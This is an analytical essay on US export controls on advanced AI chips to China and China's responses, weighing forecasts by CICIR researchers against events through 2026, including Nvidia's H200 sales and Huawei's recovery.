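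The H200 was a bigger concession, because Nvidia had not weakened it for the Chinese market. Trump allowed its sale after a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes Huang as saying that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". Li Yan attributed a similar concern to the companies in 2023, that Chinese chipmakers would gain Nvidia's customers if it left.

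BIS then approved the sale of more than 879,000 AI chips to China, out of 3.4 million that Nvidia and its competitor AMD had asked to sell, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), another Reuters report. The Pentagon lists all four as Chinese military companies, and together they account for about 31 percent of the approved chips. These approvals are hard to reconcile with the US government's military case for the controls. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who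 said that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to approve the sales faster.

Far fewer chips arrived, and Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that exports so far were "minimal". This was partly because the Chinese government required import licences. In August it let ByteDance and Tencent take their first deliveries, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Several large internet companies eventually received about 10,000 chips each. Li Yan had expected resistance from American sellers to weaken the controls. It helped to do so, but China then reduced the effect by limiting purchases.

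Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Huang resigned in November over allegations about his private life, including an affair with a suspected Chinese spy. On 17 November his interim successor, Colette Kress, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason, but political pressure is the obvious guess, and the company set up a board committee on national security and export controls the same day. Nvidia had stopped making sales for which it held American licences, the opposite of what one would expect from Li Yan's argument.

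The argument also leaves out the reasons companies may have to support wider controls. Even after lobbying against a rule for years, an American equipment maker that has lost its Chinese customers has good reason to want the rule to bind its Dutch and Japanese competitors too.

### The forecast that controls would only tighten

In May 2025, the research team of CICIR's technology and cybersecurity institute wrote that under "Trump 2.0" controls on China would "only tighten, never loosen". That was a reasonable guess at the time, since the administration had halted H20 exports to China a month earlier and BIS had just issued its warning about Huawei's chips.

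The forecast held for two months. The H200 policy relaxed a restriction that Trump had inherited from Biden, whereas the return of the H20 in July 2025 could be seen as correcting a recent decision. As of July 2026, BIS had also added no Chinese companies to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had held back more than 100 names, including the AI company DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

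A defender of the team could cite Morrison Foerster, which describes the controls since October 2022 as expanding "in fits and starts", with a clear long-term trend towards tightening. But that is a better forecast than the team's because it allows for reversals, which the team ruled out.

The team had less excuse than most for doing so, because it had just seen companies help defeat an export control. Its own article describes the months of debate that moved the government from amending the AI Diffusion Rule, which Nvidia opposed, to abandoning it. The team seems to have assumed that companies could win only when a rule affected other countries, and that the government would not listen to them on China.

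Li Yan's older point about company resistance explains the loosening better than the team's forecast does, but it doesn't explain the timing. Nvidia disliked the controls throughout, and the Biden administration tightened them anyway in October 2023 and December 2024. In 2025 the presidency passed to Trump, who was willing to trade restrictions for other things. The H200 arrangement gave his government a 25 percent charge on each sale and followed directly from talks with Xi. Meeks said this used export controls as "a bargaining chip". Li Zheng's mixed forecast of January 2025, which allowed for Trump's pragmatism, fits these events better than either Li Yan's point or the team's forecast.

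CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips came days after Huang's resignation, which suggests that Nvidia's influence had been delaying new restrictions. But Kessler had told Congress in July that more action on chips was coming, so the scandal may have affected only the timing. The Bureau of Industry and Security states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Agencies don't usually say this about their own regulations, and it may mean that officials outside the bureau had lost patience with it.

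Diplomacy did not prevent the rule either. BIS announced it just before Trump was due in Shenzhen for a regional summit and a meeting with Xi, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). The rule tightens the controls and reaches well beyond China, but American companies kept some of what they wanted, including the exemption for US-owned buyers in Southeast Asia and Brazil. Days after the rule came out, the Commerce Department was still citing the January H200 policy as the basis for its licensing decisions, so a Chinese company could still apply to buy H200s for use in China while facing new limits on renting the same chips abroad.

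## What CICIR recommends and whether self-reliance is working

In their late 2023 *Global Times* articles, Li Yan and Li Zheng mostly diagnose the problem and give their main advice only in the last sentence of each. Neither proposes retaliation, although China was already building the legal tools for it.

### What CICIR's writers advise

Li Yan wants China to keep its "strategic composure" (战略定力), develop its own technology and stay open to cooperation. This advice is so general that it is hard to disagree with. She doesn't name a technology to fund, a country to cooperate with or an agency to do the work. She is also repeating official language and policy. The China Leadership Monitor puts "strategic composure" under the first of five principles behind Beijing's response to Trump's trade war in April 2025, and technological self-reliance was state policy well before she wrote. She also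 thinks China should learn from American messaging that the narrative is worth contesting, but doesn't say who should make China's case or to whom. The government already contests it. In June 2026 a commerce ministry spokesperson accused the United States of abusing export controls in the name of national security, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026).

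Li Zheng offers the only idea in the two articles that could change a budget. He predicts that a long stalemate will "balance" how China divides its resources among all the fields in which it competes with the United States, and will push it towards more ambitious and longer-term goals. Because his institute advises the government, this is probably also a suggestion that chips should not crowd out everything else. He gives no amounts and does not list the other fields. The suggestion also depends on his view that chips are not the core American target. If he is wrong, China would be spreading its money too thinly.

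Li Yan was blunter by September 2025. In an article quoted in *Semiconductors* (Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang, 2025), she called the technology competition a long, high-pressure game and wrote that "we cannot harbor any illusions or wishful thinking". The United States had resumed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip two months earlier. Her advice implies that American concessions are temporary and that a Chinese company choosing between Nvidia and Huawei chips should not build its business on them.

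In May 2026, CICIR's Institute of American Studies went further towards endorsing confrontation, though in a text about the whole US-China relationship. The text, *The Great Changes in the World* (2026), proposes a framework of "constructive strategic stability" between the two countries. Garcia's *Lost in Translation* (2026) compares the Chinese and English versions. The Chinese version uses the phrase "seeking cooperation through struggle", while the official English has the vaguer "struggle as a tool for cooperation and stability". Garcia reads the Chinese phrase to mean that China gets cooperation on acceptable terms by resisting first.

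The report came out on Wednesday, the day Trump arrived in Beijing. Xi Jinping used the phrase "constructive strategic stability" in their talks the next day, as the South China Morning Post noted. The public record doesn't show whether CICIR influenced his wording. The report was published too late to set Xi's position for the summit, but CICIR may have suggested the phrase in private months before, or may simply have known what he was going to say.

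Much of this advice is also common in Beijing. Duchâtel and colleagues describe a May 2025 paper in which researchers at Renmin University recommended more independent research, closer ties with emerging markets and better coordination between ministries and companies on China's own export controls. CSIS's *U.S. Technology Competition with China and China's Countermeasures* translates work by two Chinese economists who wanted Beijing to improve relations with US allies and trade more with developing countries. Their advice is more specific than Li Yan's "open cooperation". When several institutions recommend the same policy and the government then adopts it, the similarity alone does not show which of them, if any, influenced the government.

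### Lu Feng's plan to strike back

A 2023 article by Lu Feng of Peking University gives much more detailed and aggressive advice than CICIR does. In CSIS's translation, Lu compares the chip trade to a nuclear standoff in which America's weapon is its technology and China's is its market. China bought $192.5 billion of chips in 2021, 34.6 percent of world sales. Lu would therefore require any foreign company that carries out US sanctions to undergo a Chinese government review before it could sell in China. If ASML stopped exporting its most advanced lithography machines to China, he would consider barring its ordinary ones too.

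Lu's industrial plan starts from the observation that China had companies at almost every stage of chipmaking, but they mostly traded with foreigners. When the Shanghai company AMEC built China's first machines for etching chips, mainland factories would not buy them, and it had to sell to Taiwanese companies. Chinese chipmakers turned to domestic suppliers only after the United States sanctioned them. Lu would first build production lines without American equipment, using Chinese, Japanese, South Korean and European machines, and then replace the foreign machines as well. He would begin at 28 nanometres, an older generation that he thought China could manage alone, and then move on to smaller sizes. A special committee answering directly to the Party leadership would run the project, as one did for China's atomic bomb.

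This contradicts Li Zheng. Lu wants to concentrate resources on chips, and Li expects a stalemate to spread them out.

Lu's industrial argument is better than his argument for retaliation. His first step needs Dutch and Japanese machines, so threatening ASML makes little sense, and both countries introduced equipment controls later that year. Chinese companies instead stockpiled the ordinary lithography machines he was willing to shut out. He also overestimated how much foreign companies need China, since ASML expects record sales in 2026 even though a much smaller share will come from Chinese customers.

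### What the Chinese government has done

China has retaliated mainly by restricting its own exports. Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues, who studied China's export control system for the Dutch government, say the Export Control Law of 2020 turned rules designed mostly to stop the spread of weapons into a tool of economic policy. They describe the system's main purpose as deterrence and coercion in economic warfare.

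China used these powers cautiously at first. Trivium China's *China showcases its export control regime with new critical minerals curbs* reports that, within 24 hours of the US controls of December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. In October 2025 it copied the US foreign direct product rule. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, explains that Announcement No. 61 required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence before shipping certain rare earth products from one foreign country to another. Rare earths are metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment. ASML was among the companies that prepared for disruption.

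Trump and Xi met at the end of that month. China postponed its new rare earth controls for a year, and the United States postponed for the same period a rule extending the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Earlier, in July 2025, the United States lifted a ban it had imposed in late May on selling chip design software to China, while China agreed to speed up rare earth shipments. These are the clearest cases of the United States making concessions on technology controls under Chinese pressure, and following the advice in CICIR's 2023 articles would not have produced them.

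Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2025), in *China's Long Economic War*, argues that this kind of measured retaliation leaves room to negotiate. The pattern continued in 2026. After the May summit, the two governments described their understanding on rare earths differently, according to a comparison by CISTEC (2026), a Japanese centre for export control. The American statement said China would address shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. In the Chinese statement, the only promises were to study each side's reasonable concerns and to review applications for civilian use under Chinese law. In June, China restricted exports to ten American companies, including two trying to build a rare earth industry in the United States. Analysts quoted in NTU's *Beijing restricts exports to US rare earth, defence firms* (2026) saw this as a calibrated response to the Pentagon's expansion of its blacklist.

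In October 2026, the commerce ministry moved from minerals to software and know-how, proposing export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne, the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not offering them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, and it exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. The ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. These exemptions make the draft compatible with Li Yan's call for openness, though many other policies would be too.

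The Chinese government has done something close to Lu's idea of controlling demand. Duchâtel and colleagues report that in September 2025 regulators told large technology companies to stop testing a chip that Nvidia had designed for China. They also cite a Reuters report that in November the government required state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips.

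Luck and Gray, in *The Hidden Risk of Rising U.S.-PRC Tensions*, examined four episodes between August 2020 and February 2025 and concluded that China's export controls developed largely in direct response to American ones. This is a simpler explanation for the retaliation than scholars' advice.

### Huawei's recovery

In October 2023 Li Yan said nobody could accurately measure the effect of the US controls, because it was too early and because the chip industry is a complex, changing ecosystem that an observer sees only in part. Three years later the first reason is weaker. Huawei, which has been subject to the controls longest, offers the most complete figures.

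Most of the figures below come from *Backfire* (Balbontin, 2025), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. ITIF receives funding from the technology industry, which has an interest in looser controls. *Backfire* argues that the controls made Huawei stronger and hurt American companies, but the market shares are less one-sided than that argument suggests.

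| Huawei's share of | Before the full controls | Low point | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment, worldwide | 29% (early 2018) | not given | 31% (2024) |
| Smartphones, worldwide | 20% (2019) | almost zero | 4% (December 2024) |
| Smartphones, China | 38% (2020) | about 5% (2021) | about 18% (April 2025) |
| Smartphone processors, worldwide | 16% (mid-2020) | zero (mid-2022) | 4% (early 2025) |

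Huawei held its position in network equipment, with a 31 percent share in 2024 (34 percent in Balbontin's summary), up two points since 2018 in both versions. It lost most of its phone business abroad and has recovered about half its former share in China. Some of the decline in China is because Huawei's share no longer includes Honor, the budget brand it sold in 2020 so that Honor could keep buying foreign chips.

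Huawei now depends much more on China, which provided 71 percent of its revenue in 2024, up from 59 percent in 2019. Balbontin writes that revenue from the rest of the world fell by 7 percent between those years, but this fits the other figures only if it means 7 percent a year, or about 30 percent in total. Adjusted for inflation, Huawei's total revenue of $124 billion in 2024 was still below its 2020 peak.

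Balbontin's case that Huawei has become stronger rests more on what the company can now make itself. Huawei spent an average of 20 percent of revenue on research from 2019 to 2023, more than any competitor except Intel. Its own operating system runs on over a billion devices, and Huawei says it replaced more than 13,000 components with alternatives. The Chinese government helped with about $30 billion for chip plants. But Balbontin also shows that Huawei started preparing in 2012, after a critical report from the US Congress, and that its research budget more than tripled between 2013 and 2020. The controls therefore do not account for all of its independence.

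### What American suppliers lost

Balbontin estimates that American companies lost at least $33 billion in sales to Huawei between 2021 and 2024. Before the controls, about a third of Huawei's operating costs went to American suppliers. Licence data are secret, so Balbontin assumes that the share then fell to 15 percent, which is cautious because anecdotal evidence suggests 5 to 10 percent. His four estimates of the loss range from $33.9 billion to $46.9 billion, depending on whether Huawei would have grown as fast as its Western rivals and whether it would have dropped American suppliers by 2027 anyway.

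The method counts only sales to Huawei. When Huawei's phone sales collapsed, customers bought other phones, many of which contain American chips, so the net loss to the American industry was probably smaller. Individual suppliers could still lose revenue. Qorvo, which makes radio chips, got 13 percent of its revenue from Huawei in 2019 and 5 percent in 2021, after which it stopped reporting significant sales to Huawei.

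Balbontin also cites Teradyne, an American maker of chip-testing machines. The United States had not coordinated the Huawei controls with Japan, so Huawei could switch to Teradyne's Japanese competitor Advantest, whose share of the world market rose from 43 percent in 2020 to 58 percent in 2024. Huawei is one of many customers, so it cannot explain the whole increase, but the example supports Balbontin's recommendation that the United States impose export controls jointly with allies or not at all.

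### Advanced chips, machines and computing power

Duchâtel and colleagues found that semiconductors, the industry the controls target, were the only one of the ten priority sectors in China's "Made in China 2025" plan to miss the government's targets. Supporters of the controls take this as evidence that the controls work. Others think China will meet the targets later. The missed targets alone don't show which view is right, because China may have missed them because they were too ambitious.

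Huawei's phone processors are a better measure. In 2018 Huawei launched a 7-nanometre processor that TSMC made in Taiwan. The 2020 controls ended that arrangement, and Huawei's phones did not have a 7-nanometre processor made in China until 2023. By then China could make such a chip without TSMC, but Huawei was using the same generation of chip as five years earlier, while its competitors had moved on.

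Results in AI chips are similarly mixed. By 2025 Chinese analysts considered Huawei's Ascend 910C better than Nvidia's H20, but Nvidia had weakened the H20 to satisfy US rules. Huawei expected a later model, the 910D, to match the H100, which Nvidia had launched in 2022. Production volume was the larger problem. Balbontin, who thinks the controls failed, still reported in October 2025 that Huawei could not make enough chips to meet Chinese demand within the next year, even with three new plants.

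Nvidia and AMD applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, which suggests that the shortage lasted into 2026. Customers might have bought fewer than that, so the figure is only a rough guide to the size of the shortage.

The main bottlenecks are advanced lithography machines and the software for designing the most advanced chips. Chinese design software has improved for older generations of chips, but in May 2025 one Chinese industry analyst still expected the United States to keep its lead in software for chips below 3 nanometres. Duchâtel and colleagues list "breakthroughs" at 7 to 10 nanometres among China's aims for 2026 to 2030. China already makes 7-nanometre chips by printing repeatedly on older machines, so this aim suggests that the government does not consider that method good enough. The government is more confident about older chips and wants China to have half of the world's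 production capacity for them by 2030.

### Why investment and harm can go together

Balbontin measures what Huawei has built since 2019, while defenders of the controls measure how far behind China remains. Both can be right, because a Chinese factory that can't buy the best machines may spend more than before and still produce fewer good chips than it would have with them.

The controls speed up investment mostly by giving domestic toolmakers customers. AMEC made etching machines before the sanctions, but mainland chipmakers had little reason to risk a production line on them when they could buy proven foreign ones. Once they could not, domestic toolmakers got orders, which brought them money and practice. Qiao-Franco and colleagues describe Huawei organising this process across the industry and warn that it may defeat the purpose of the US controls. The harm comes before any benefit, which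 is why some Chinese analysts speak of "short-term pressure, long-term acceleration" (短期承压,长期加速).

Removing the controls would not necessarily stop the investment. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* says China's leaders identified advanced chips as a strategic weakness over a decade ago, and argues that Beijing wants both American chips and a domestic industry.

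Beijing has since shown that it prefers domestic chips to better American ones when it has to choose. The US trade representative said that the two sides did not discuss chip controls at the May 2026 summit, and Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) points out that China had itself been restricting imports of American chips, even where the domestic alternatives were worse. These restrictions make Li Yan's measurement problem harder than it was in 2023. Part of China's shortage of computing power now comes from its own import limits, and a count of the chips in Chinese data centres can't separate their effect from that of American controls.
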